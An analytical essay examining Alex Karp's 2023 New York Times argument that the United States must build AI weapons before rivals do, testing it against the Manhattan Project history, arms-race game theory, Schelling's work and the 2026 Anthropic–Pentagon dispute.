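# Alex Karp's "Our Oppenheimer Moment" and the case for building AI weapons before rivals do

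## What did Karp argue in July 2023?

On July 25, 2023, the New York Times published "Our Oppenheimer Moment: The Creation of A.I. Weapons", a guest essay by Alex Karp, chief executive of the American software company Palantir Technologies. Karp (2023) argues that the United States must build AI weapons because its adversaries will, and he compares this decision to the one atomic scientists faced in the 1940s. An AI weapon is a weapon that depends on artificial intelligence, or AI-based software that soldiers use to find, choose or strike targets. Some AI weapons are autonomous, meaning they can select and attack targets without further human action once someone switches them on. Karp discusses autonomous weapons, but he mostly describes targeting software.

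Karp, born in New York in 1967, had no technical training when he entered the software business. He studied philosophy at Haverford College and law at Stanford, where he met the investor Peter Thiel, and in 2002 he earned a doctorate in social theory in Frankfurt with a thesis on aggression. Soon afterwards he, Thiel and three others started Palantir. Karp was not a Republican when he wrote the essay. He had voted for Hillary Clinton and had called himself a socialist in 2018, so party loyalty is unlikely to explain his scorn for "coastal elites".

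Palantir began in 2003 with software for US intelligence agencies hunting terrorists, according to its *Form 10-K* for 2025, the company's annual report to American regulators. Its products bring an organisation's scattered data together so that staff can act on it. Gotham does this for armies and intelligence services, combining feeds from many sensors in near real time and helping officers plan missions. Foundry does much the same for businesses. In 2023 the company added AIP, which connects other firms' large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to a customer's data. Government customers provided 54% of Palantir's $4.5 billion revenue in 2025. Quarterly revenue had since risen 96% to $2.3 billion by the report of November 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*), and American businesses were for the first time paying the company more than the American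 government did (Dina, 2026, *Palantir’s US commercial revenue tops government for the first time*).

Karp opens with J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who ran the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The project was the secret US government programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Oppenheimer's team tested a bomb in New Mexico in July 1945, three weeks before the US bombed Hiroshima. Karp acknowledges Oppenheimer's ambivalence, quoting his remark that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead, and argue about what to do with it afterwards. He also quotes the 1947 lecture in which Oppenheimer said that the physicists "have known sin".

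### The week of publication

Christopher Nolan's film "Oppenheimer" opened on July 21, four days before Karp's essay appeared. In *Not everyone is against A.I. weapons research. Here's why*, the newsletter that introduced Karp to readers, Jeremy Ashkenas (2023), graphics director of the newspaper's opinion section, recalls Nolan telling the Guardian that leading AI researchers were already speaking of their own "Oppenheimer moment", so the phrase in Karp's title was already in use. Karp never mentions the film, but McKay, in *Palantir CEO Argues US Must Develop AI Weapons Despite Ethical Concerns*, thought it was the likely inspiration, and a day later Fortune (2023) called Karp the latest of many to compare AI with the bomb.

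That same Friday, President Biden had hosted Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House. Palantir was not among them. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the seven companies promised, among other things, to test their systems before release, partly with outside experts, and to protect the files that make up a trained model from theft. The commitments contained nothing about weapons.

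Karp's main opponents were people who wanted to go further than that. In March 2023 researchers and executives signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. The letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. Signers included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter had just over 1,100 signatures when Fortune (2023) reported on it on March 29, and more than 33,000 by July, according to Karp. He tells his readers to be sceptical when "the elites of Silicon Valley" ask for a pause, and suggests that some of them distrust the public. The phrase "elites of Silicon Valley" fits Musk and Wozniak better than the signers as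 a whole, who included over 1,500 professors according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

Karp also criticizes "one commentator", whom he doesn't name, who had predicted in Time magazine that everyone on Earth would die if anybody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions. This was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky had refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide stop to large training runs, with no exception for militaries.

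Most opinion pieces published that year called for some kind of restraint, and Ashkenas presented Karp's essay as a clear statement of the opposing view. Ashkenas disagreed with Karp. He thought nobody should build intelligent killing machines and that America should seek an agreement with its adversaries not to build them. But he expected Karp's reasoning to win in "the halls of military power" unless a strong global effort to stop it began at once.

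### The argument in steps

Karp's argument has five premises, scattered through a newspaper essay among asides on chatbots and Silicon Valley culture.

1. AI may do to the politics of this century what nuclear arms did to the last. Karp calls the capabilities of the newest systems "far less visible but equally significant" when he sets them beside the bomb.

2. America's rivals will build military AI whatever America does. "Our adversaries will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates," he writes. The result is an arms race, a contest in which each side builds weapons because it expects the other to, and in Karp's view "it has begun".

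3. Hostile states bargain on the strength of what they could do to each other. The means to use force, joined to a believable threat of using it, is "often the foundation of any effective negotiation with an adversary". Here Karp leans on the game theorist Thomas Schelling, who wrote that "the power to hurt is bargaining power".

4. That force will come from code. Free societies cannot prevail by moral appeal alone and need hard power, the ability to get one's way by force or the threat of it; and "hard power in this century will be built on software".

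5. The engineers who could write the software refuse. Many of them will happily write programs that place advertisements, Karp complains, "but they will not build software for the U.S. Marines". His evidence is a pair of staff protests, at Google in 2018 and at Microsoft in 2019.

Karp concludes from these points that the United States and its allies need "a more intimate collaboration between the state and the technology sector" soon.

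The argument depends most on its second premise, which Karp supports least. He cites no foreign weapons programme, and the word "China" does not occur in the essay. He mentions Russia only because people had asked when Palantir, which had never been in the country, would leave it. Ashkenas names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and finds it hard to imagine a different outcome without credible evidence that such countries would stay out of the race. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who doubts the premise, which is reasonable when an opponent's plans are secret. It is also a weaker claim than Karp's unqualified "They will proceed", because evidence or an agreement could change the answer.

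Karp also assumes, without saying so, that building AI weapons would make America safer and not merely make everyone build faster. He comes closest to defending this when he asserts, in a single sentence and without further argument, that lasting peace often depends on "a credible threat of war". This is deterrence, or preventing an attack by making attackers expect to lose more than they would gain.

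In his conclusion, Karp names no weapon that the Pentagon lacks, no sum of money and no law that Congress should pass. He cites as a precedent the letter that Albert Einstein, with the physicist Leo Szilard, wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt in the summer of 1939 to urge work on an atomic weapon. Karp highlights their request for "permanent contact" between the government and the physicists, and he wants the same closeness between Washington and the software industry. He called for a "new Manhattan Project" in 2025, but in this essay he mentions the original only once, in the first sentence, and does not propose another.

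### What Karp concedes

Karp concedes that his opponents' worries are "not unjustified" and that joining weapons to increasingly autonomous software "necessarily brings risks". He also accepts that nobody understands how the models work, including the people who build them. The signers of the pause letter had said this in nearly the same words, but they advised the opposite course.

Karp and the Future of Life Institute used the same study. Researchers led by Sébastien Bubeck at Microsoft had asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail so that the pile would stand. Earlier models had failed to describe a workable arrangement. GPT-4 proposed laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three square, resting the laptop on the eggs, and putting the bottle on the laptop and the nail on the bottle cap, point upwards. The answer impressed people because it seemed to require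 some grasp of how objects behave, such as that a single egg rolls but nine in a square can carry a flat load. Karp retells the experiment as a sign of how fast the models were improving, and the Future of Life Institute had cited the study in a footnote as evidence that AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks. The puzzle is now dated. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates AI agents by the length of the software tasks they can complete, and since May 2026 it has carried a warning that its tests cannot reliably measure models beyond 16 hours of expert human work.

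Karp's most concrete concession is a safety proposal. He wants engineers and regulators to limit the ability of AI programs to "autonomously integrate with other systems", and his examples are electrical grids, defence and intelligence networks, and air traffic control. He adds that the machine must stay "subordinate to its creator", and he considers these limits more urgent than policing what chatbots say. The proposal is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, because an AI weapon is of little use unless somebody connects it to a defence network. Presumably "autonomously" means that people may connect the software but it may not connect itself, though Karp does not spell this out. He also does not say whether a human being should have to approve each strike, which is the central question in most disputes about autonomous weapons.

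### Two questions treated as one

Karp argues as if a single answer would settle both whether laboratories should pause training the strongest general models and whether the United States should build military applications of AI. Early on, he describes a choice about whether to halt "the most advanced forms of artificial intelligence", by which he means large language models. Some paragraphs later he turns to lethal weapons and their risks, then immediately calls the suggestion to halt "these technologies" misguided. By then, "these technologies" could mean chatbots or armed drones. When he goes on to say that adversaries will not pause, he is talking about technologies with military uses and no longer discusses the people who had proposed a pause.

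In its open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked only for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It said this did not mean "a pause on AI development in general", and the letter does not mention weapons. In answers to common questions published on March 31, the institute added that the pause would not affect systems already on the market and would apply only to the very few developers able to train something stronger than GPT-4. Palantir, which connects its customers to other companies' models, was not one of those developers and could have kept selling all its existing products. The institute also supported arms control for autonomous weapons, at the United Nations and elsewhere, but as a separate cause with its own negotiations.

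A person could therefore sign the pause letter and still want the Pentagon to buy targeting software. An engineer could also see no reason to stop training larger models but decline to help aim missiles with them.

Karp's worry about rivals applies to the first question, and the Future of Life Institute had given two answers to it four months before he wrote. It said that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by developing a system that may be uncontrollable. The first answer is weaker than it looks. The pause proposed in the letter was to last "at least" six months, and the institute admitted that the safety measures it wanted would take longer than that, so a sceptic could fairly ask what would end the pause. The second answer addresses the central disagreement, but Karp does not respond to it, even though he agrees that nobody understands the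 models.

Karp's reply to the letter is relevant if military strength is going to depend on the strongest general models, because a pause in training them would then also be a pause in arming. He hints at this when he says that the research could revolutionise "everything from military operations to medicine". This was a defensible bet in July 2023, but he gives no argument for it and no example of a language model doing military work. The military software he does describe is Palantir's own, which American and allied forces were already using and could have kept using during a pause in training models beyond GPT-4.

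## Does the comparison with the atomic bomb show that America must race?

Karp uses the atomic bomb to show how much is at stake and to suggest that America should race to build AI weapons. Readers who accept the comparison will tend to accept the race as well, because the United States built the bomb first, won the war and led the West afterwards. But even if AI matters as much as the bomb, the case for racing depends on whether AI weapons share the features that made it sensible to build the bomb first.

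### How alike are the bomb and AI?

The American government built the atomic bomb in secret and owned every copy, whereas private companies build today's AI and the Pentagon has to buy it from them. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, an essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), jokingly imagines Oppenheimer running a private company with two bombs in stock and telling the government that his board is not comfortable with dropping them on Japanese cities. Karp's complaint about reluctant engineers only makes sense where private companies can refuse the government like this. Because the government doesn't own the AI laboratories, it has to persuade the companies that do, so this difference from the bomb helps Karp's argument.

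AI weapons also spread more easily. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make them are expensive and hard to hide. Eighty years after the first test, only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Anyone who buys or steals targeting software can copy it for almost nothing, although training the strongest general models takes chips that are hard to get. A lead in AI weapons will therefore probably be shorter, and so less valuable, than a lead in nuclear weapons.

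One bomb destroyed Hiroshima. The software Karp describes helps officers find targets faster, but someone still has to fire a missile or shell at each one. An army that adopted such software a year late might lose battles and many soldiers, but its government would not have to choose, as Japan's did in August 1945, between surrendering and losing more cities to atomic bombs. A general AI system that could disable an enemy's defences all at once would be much more like the bomb. Karp hints at power on that scale when he calls AI "equally significant", but he doesn't describe any system that has it.

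A rival's AI weapons are harder to check than its nuclear weapons. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and seismographs can detect underground tests. But an inspector examining a drone from the outside can't tell whether its software waits for a person's approval before it attacks, and the owner can change that overnight with an update. The difficulty of inspecting software is the best argument Karp has for racing, but his essay doesn't make it.

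### What the atomic scientists did next

Einstein and Szilard wrote to Roosevelt because they feared a German bomb. Their letter ends with the news that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Karp quotes the letter's appeals for quick action and for permanent contact between the administration and physicists, but never mentions Germany.

That fear was reasonable in 1939 but turned out to be mistaken. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Germans had concluded by late 1942 that an attempt to make a bomb would probably fail, and they never built anything like the Manhattan Project's factories. Houghton's history of wartime scientific intelligence recounts that American officials meanwhile believed Germany was well ahead. They learned otherwise in November 1944, when the Alsos Mission, a team they had sent to Europe to find out, went through German papers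 in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the mission's scientific work, later called these papers "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons, in a recollection included in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. Bernstein and Cassidy describe how a group of German physicists held by the British in 1945 also believed Germany was far ahead, until they heard about Hiroshima.

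Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who worked at Los Alamos with the British team, acted on the discovery. He had joined to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, say over dinner that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When it became clear late that year that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Other scientists who had feared a German bomb stayed. In *Rotblat Account*, he attributes this mostly to curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right, which is close to the "technically sweet" temptation that Karp quotes from Oppenheimer. Some expected the bomb to save American lives in the war with Japan, and some worried about their careers. Forty years later Rotblat admitted he couldn't promise to behave differently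 if the same situation arose again.

Szilard also changed course. By June 1945 he was serving on a committee of project scientists in Chicago, chaired by the physicist James Franck. In *The Franck Report* (1945), the committee told the Secretary of War that America could keep the bomb to itself for only a few years, because scientists elsewhere already knew the basic facts, and it urged international control. It also warned that a surprise attack on Japan would mean "a flying start" to an arms race, and said that if the race was inevitable, the United States should delay it as long as possible to lengthen its lead (reprinted on the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk, 2011). This is a problem for Karp's argument, because the committee recommended restraint even if rivals were going to proceed.

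Oppenheimer was on the other side of that dispute. He sat on the Scientific Panel, which rejected the committee's proposal to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place first. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the panel thought that no technical test would persuade Japan to surrender. After the war, Oppenheimer helped write the plan in the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), under which an international agency would take over the dangerous activities and leave other research free. The officials who forwarded the plan saw "little hope" in an agency that could only police national programmes. Karp says that Oppenheimer came to regret the bomb but not that he then worked on a way to control it. He also doesn't mention Rotblat or the Franck committee.

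The end of this story supports Karp's argument. The Soviet Union rejected the American version of the plan at the United Nations, kept building, and tested a bomb in August 1949, almost four years before American experts expected one. "They will proceed" would have been true of Stalin, but it was largely false of Hitler's Germany, and the Manhattan Project continued after its leaders learned this. Secrets that spies took from Los Alamos also helped the Soviet programme, so the American project sped up the rival it is now supposed to have been racing.

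### From "they will proceed" to "so must we"

Suppose two countries each decide whether to build AI weapons. The scores below are invented for illustration, and a higher score means a better result for the country that gets it.

| What the countries do | If building alone pays | If building alone backfires |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| Both build | 2 each | 2 each |
| Only one builds | builder 4, abstainer 1 | builder 2.5, abstainer 1 |

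If a country prefers building alone to both sides holding back, it does better by building whether or not its rival builds. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival builds. Both countries therefore build and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if neither built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If accidents or the danger of escalation reduce the lone builder's score to 2.5, a country should hold back when its rival verifiably does, since holding back would then score 3 against 2.5 for building. It should still build if its rival builds.

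Karp's inference holds in both columns if his rivals will build regardless of what America does. It fails if building alone backfires and the rivals are waiting to see what America does. In that case the decision depends on how confident a government can be that its rival will hold back. If the chance of that is *p*, holding back scores an average of 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, and building scores an average of 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p*. Holding back is better only when *p* is greater than two-thirds.

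Two-thirds is a lot of confidence to have in an enemy whose software nobody can inspect. A defender of Karp can say that no responsible government would be that confident without inspection, and that a country that abstains on trust risks the worst score in the table. A dishonest rival might even sign an agreement to gain time. I don't think appeals to the scientists' consciences answer this objection, because answering it requires a way to check on the rival.

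Inspection would help even where a country gains by building alone. Suppose inspectors detect a secret builder with probability *q*, early enough for the other country to catch up, so that the builder gets 2 instead of 4. Cheating is then worth 4 − 2*q* on average, which is less than the 3 from complying if *q* is above one-half. Inspectors could detect nuclear tests and missile silos that reliably and that early, but whether they could do the same for software is an open question.

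Two frightened countries would build in either column, so watching both build would not show which column they are in. Better evidence would be how often AI weapons in use hit the wrong people or start a fight that no commander ordered. It would also help to know how long a lead lasts, and whether a rival has ever slowed down when America did. Karp presents none of this evidence. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, a study of races that did not end in war, lists reasons why such evidence is hard to interpret, including bluffing, poor intelligence and governments that don't fully control their own programmes.

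William Hartung, who researches the arms industry, has questioned how long any lead would last. In *At This Point, Silicon Valley Militarists Aren't Just Greedy—They're Bloodthirsty*, Hartung (2025) responds to "The Technological Republic", in which Karp and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska argue that America and its allies should keep "exclusive control" of the best battlefield AI. Hartung replies that opponents of international control expected America to keep its lead in the bomb after 1945, and that predictions of permanent American superiority proved to be "wishful thinking". This is a good objection to exclusive control, but it is weaker against the essay, where Karp asks only for "an advantage", because a government may well prefer a four-year lead to none. Hartung also says that China has the money and the talent to join the race, which supports Karp's premise.

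Hartung's second objection is broader. He writes that American wonder weapons, from the "electronic battlefield" in Vietnam to Ronald Reagan's missile shield, disappointed because they didn't work as advertised, enemies found cheap countermeasures, or morale and local knowledge decided the war. If AI weapons also disappoint, the abstainer's score of 1 is too low, and a country might do better to spend its money on countermeasures.

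Karp and Zamiska argue that the nuclear race kept the peace. In a passage reprinted in OODA Loop's *American Tech Companies Need to Help Build AI Weaponry*, they point out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, though they concede that the world came close to catastrophe dozens of times. Hartung credits luck as much as design for this record. Even if deterrence deserves most of the credit, it rests on the certainty that an attacker's own cities would be destroyed, and better targeting software doesn't obviously create a similar certainty.

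### What Schelling meant

Karp takes his theory of bargaining from Thomas Schelling's "Arms and Influence" (1966). In the first chapter, "The Diplomacy of Violence," Schelling separates brute force, which takes what it wants, from coercion, which threatens pain so that an enemy will choose to give way. Karp quotes the line "To be coercive, violence has to be anticipated" and moves on to the power to hurt, skipping the sentence in between, "And it has to be avoidable by accommodation." Schelling explains that a threat works only if the victim also believes he will be spared if he complies. Karp demands a credible threat, but he doesn't say what America's adversaries would have to do to be spared.

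Karp's example is also odd, because he had been talking about negotiation, and software for "the more systematic targeting and elimination of enemies on the battlefield" looks more like Schelling's brute force than a threat held in reserve. It may still be a reason to race, since brute strength matters only relative to the enemy's, but that reason is about winning battles.

Schelling had already spent years studying weapons that give both sides a reason to shoot first. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, he asks whether two countries that both prefer peace could reason themselves into war (Schelling, 1958). He imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both men would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

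In the version in Schelling's (1980) "The Strategy of Conflict", each country gets 1 from peace, 0 from a war that both start at once, 0.5 from a successful surprise attack, and −0.5 from suffering one. Schelling then adds a chance that a country attacks through error or irrationality. If that chance is 0.2 on each side, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both wait. At 0.8, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The switch from waiting to attacking comes at one-half, much as it came at two-thirds in the AI example.

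Schelling had expected each side's fear to gradually increase the other's. In his model, this doesn't happen between players who calculate calmly, because they either attack or wait. It happens only when he assumes that players can become nervous, so that each is more likely to shoot as the other grows more frightened. He also found that a country can gain by visibly reducing its own ability to strike by surprise, or by paying for its enemy's alarm system. Building weapons is slower than firing them, so the result doesn't apply directly to Karp's race, but it does show that more power to attack can make a country less safe.

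This work led Schelling to arms control. In "Strategy and Arms Control" (1961), he and Morton Halperin treated it as cooperation between enemies to make war less likely, less destructive and less expensive to prepare for. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005, first published in 1960), Schelling keeps deterrence as the basis of American security and tries to make it more stable. He writes that weapons had "inhumanly compressed" the time for the gravest decisions, and that enemies could share an interest in changing this even if they didn't trust each other.

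His example was the pause in nuclear testing then under way. The two sides had no written agreement and no right to inspect, but each expected the other to resume testing if it did. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Two years later both countries signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground, where they were hardest to detect. I think this supports both camps, because the two enemies did restrain themselves without inspection, but only until one of them resumed testing. Schelling also warned that weapons change so quickly that a limit may be out of date before anyone signs it, which is a worse problem for software than it was for missiles.

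### The race and the talks since 2023

Karp could have cited some evidence for the race he describes. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, although, as the journalist David Meyer remarked, decisive evidence about China was not public when the essay appeared. The Pentagon had been using AI to analyse drone footage since 2017. In August 2023, a month after the essay, it announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. The deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, presented it as a response to China's advantage in numbers. Each government was arming with the other in mind. That fits Karp's account, but it also fits his critics' account, since a public programme like Replicator may have prompted China to arm further.

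Ashkenas had answered the essay by calling for an agreement with America's adversaries, and in April 2024 the Austrian government tried to start one by inviting officials from 144 countries to Vienna to discuss autonomous weapons. According to Klare (2024), in *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation*, the foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, told them, "This is the Oppenheimer moment of our generation." Schallenberg meant that the time for making rules was running out. He wanted states to prohibit weapons that cannot comply with international law and to regulate the rest. Most of those present favoured a binding treaty, but some, including the United States, Britain and Japan, preferred to leave the matter to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN forum where any member can block a decision.

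That forum met in Geneva in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying the Guardian's reporting, says that more than 100 states wanted a binding treaty but an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to American opposition as well. Stanciuc's *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026) reports that the 128 member countries will keep talking until 2028. Russia's conduct is the best evidence yet for Karp's claim that America's adversaries "will proceed". But because Washington also resisted, the talks did not show whether Moscow would have held out alone.

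China and the United States have made a little more progress with each other. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi agreed on new AI safety talks in Beijing in May 2026. Former American officials told Chow, for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), that Washington could learn from such talks how far China had got and where it was vulnerable, which is the sort of information Karp's premise needs. In September a group of American and Chinese security experts proposed safeguards modelled on nuclear ones. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), they warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, a government might have minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it.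 It would face the same problem as the homeowner in Schelling's burglar example, with less time to think.

Then in November, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. The promise covers more than nuclear weapons, and it shows that Beijing will accept a limit, at least in words. It does not stop either country from building AI weapons, and neither has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). It also gives American officers nothing to inspect if they want to know whether a Chinese drone unit is keeping it.

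## Do engineers owe the military their work, and does Palantir's interest matter?

Karp says that engineers who refuse to write software for AI weapons owe their country a debt. He writes that the "wunderkinder of Silicon Valley" built fortunes and business empires in a country that in many cases made their rise possible, yet they decline to support the state that protects them. He advises them to understand the debt "even if it remains unpaid".

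Karp gives no examples of what the state did for engineers, but some are easy to find. The internet began as a project of a research agency that the Defense Department funds, as Meyer notes in *Palantir’s Alex Karp promotes the A.I. military-industrial complex* (2023). It is harder to show that such support gives engineers a duty to write targeting software.

### What a debt to a country requires

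Karp's argument is very old. In Plato's "Crito", Socrates imagines the laws of Athens telling him that he must obey them because they raised and educated him. The philosopher A. John Simmons objected in 1979 that gratitude doesn't determine what we should give in return, and that a benefactor has no special right to decide this. People repay their countries by paying taxes, sitting on juries or teaching in public schools. Even when the United States drafted men to fight, it let conscientious objectors do civilian work instead, so the government accepted that citizens could meet this kind of obligation without handling weapons.

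Karp could appeal to fairness instead. Marines take risks that protect everyone, and a person who enjoys the protection but won't help looks like a free rider. But nobody calls dentists free riders for not building weapons. Karp would have to add that engineers have a rare skill the country urgently needs, like doctors in an epidemic. That is a better argument, but it depends entirely on the urgency. If a rival is about to gain a dangerous lead, engineers have a reason to help whether or not America made them rich.

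Karp also treats two groups as one. The fortunes belong mostly to founders and investors, who on his account owed the most and were already trying to do military work. The protest letters he quotes came from employees, who objected to contracts their bosses had signed.

Karp's complaint that engineers will build advertising software but not software for the Marines is effective because advertising seems a poor use of so much talent. But it doesn't show that they are hypocrites, since a person can think advertising is trivial and killing is serious, and refuse to work only on the second. Karp himself treats military work as a choice when he talks to his staff. Meyer recalls him saying earlier in 2023 that employees unhappy with Palantir's military contracts should leave.

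### Two protests and no poll

Google engineers were helping to build software for Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for using AI to recognise objects in drone footage. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter against the work and around a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced it would let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out building weapons. Its parent company had some 85,000 employees at the time, so fewer than one in twenty had signed.

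The Microsoft protest in February 2019 was against a $479 million contract to adapt the company's HoloLens headsets to show soldiers maps and sensor images. The protest letter had only dozens of signatures when it became public. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that the company would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect them. Two years later the Army agreed to buy headsets in a deal worth up to $22 billion. Karp cites the protest as evidence that the military can't get the software it needs, but he doesn't mention that the protest failed.

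Karp then says he fears that engineers' views have drifted from "the center of gravity of American public opinion", but he cites no survey of either group. A 2020 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that most of the American AI professionals it surveyed were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects, and that they were more willing when the purpose was humanitarian. In an Ipsos poll taken the same year for a campaign that wants to ban autonomous weapons, a small majority of Americans opposed them. The question was about weapons that choose their own targets, not software like Maven, so the result doesn't show that the public sided with Google's protesters. But it also doesn't support Karp's suggestion that the public is more hawkish than engineers are.

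### From refusing the work to setting its terms

The companies' reluctance did not last long. In January 2024 OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its list of prohibited uses, but still banned using its models to develop weapons. In February 2025 Google removed its promise not to build weapons or surveillance tools that break international norms. Its executives said that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead, which is close to Karp's argument. That summer the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Karp's fifth premise, that the engineers refuse, was therefore out of date within two years, at least as a description of what their companies would do, and he may reasonably count that as a success.

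The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was over whether a company that already works for the military may limit what the military does with its product. Anthropic was a willing supplier. Defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and its terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked it to permit "all lawful uses". According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

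On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" and gave Anthropic three days to drop them. If it didn't, he would label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The label would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security, even though using the act would treat the company as essential to it. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, Hegseth applied the label, and the government signed a deal with OpenAI for classified work.

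Karp's company was involved in this dispute because the Pentagon mainly used Claude through Palantir's software. In early March, he went beyond his 2023 argument about what engineers owe the state and warned executives at a conference that if Silicon Valley takes white-collar jobs and also lets down the military, the result will be "nationalization of our technology" (Gioino, 2026, *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*). The warning was plausible, since Hegseth had already threatened to use the Defense Production Act.

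A week later he set out his position more carefully to Mathews (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products*. He was "totally in favor" of limits on how domestic agencies use AI, and thought technology companies should agree on them together. He wanted the Pentagon to have "wide license" against foreign enemies, but said he would support "very heavy" legal constraints if he knew that China, Russia and Iran wouldn't build such weapons. This position is more conditional than anything in the essay, and openly depends on what rivals do and whether anyone can verify it.

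Karp also told Mathews that the Pentagon had no plans to use these products on Americans. If so, the clause on surveillance would not have restricted anything it planned to do. Hegseth seems to have objected on principle, since he told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department.

Judges have disagreed about the government's response. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public, though she wrote that the Pentagon was free to pick another supplier. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington, applying a different statute, voted two to one to uphold the government's labelling of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised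 (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse expects it to agree (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, says that the Pentagon has already replaced Claude, without any effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

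Some engineers are still uneasy. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Their employers were competing for the same Pentagon work.

### Should a private company hold the bomb?

Erik Torenberg wrote the a16z essay about a privately owned atomic bomb in response to this dispute. His imaginary company sells President Truman a bomb with a kill switch that disarms it near cities, but keeps its own arsenal of bombs with no kill switch. Torenberg thinks the weapons will be built anyway, so the only question left is whom to trust with them. He argues that anyone who objects to the government controlling them should explain "why they believe someone else deserves that power".

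The comparison is misleading in one important respect, because Anthropic had no kill switch. Judge Lin found that the company's limits existed only in the contract, and that it couldn't enforce them technically or directly see how the military used Claude. In the story, Truman also has only one seller, whereas Hegseth boasted of having many. A company that won't sell its product for one purpose isn't taking over the government's decisions if the government can buy elsewhere.

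Torenberg's question is harder to answer if one laboratory gets well ahead of the others, because its unelected chief executive could then decide what the armed forces are able to do by refusing to help them. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) makes a more practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that officers can't plan around essential software if its maker reserves control over lawful uses. That is a good reason to settle the terms before relying on a supplier, or to choose a different one, but a weaker reason to stop other defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, as Hegseth tried to do.

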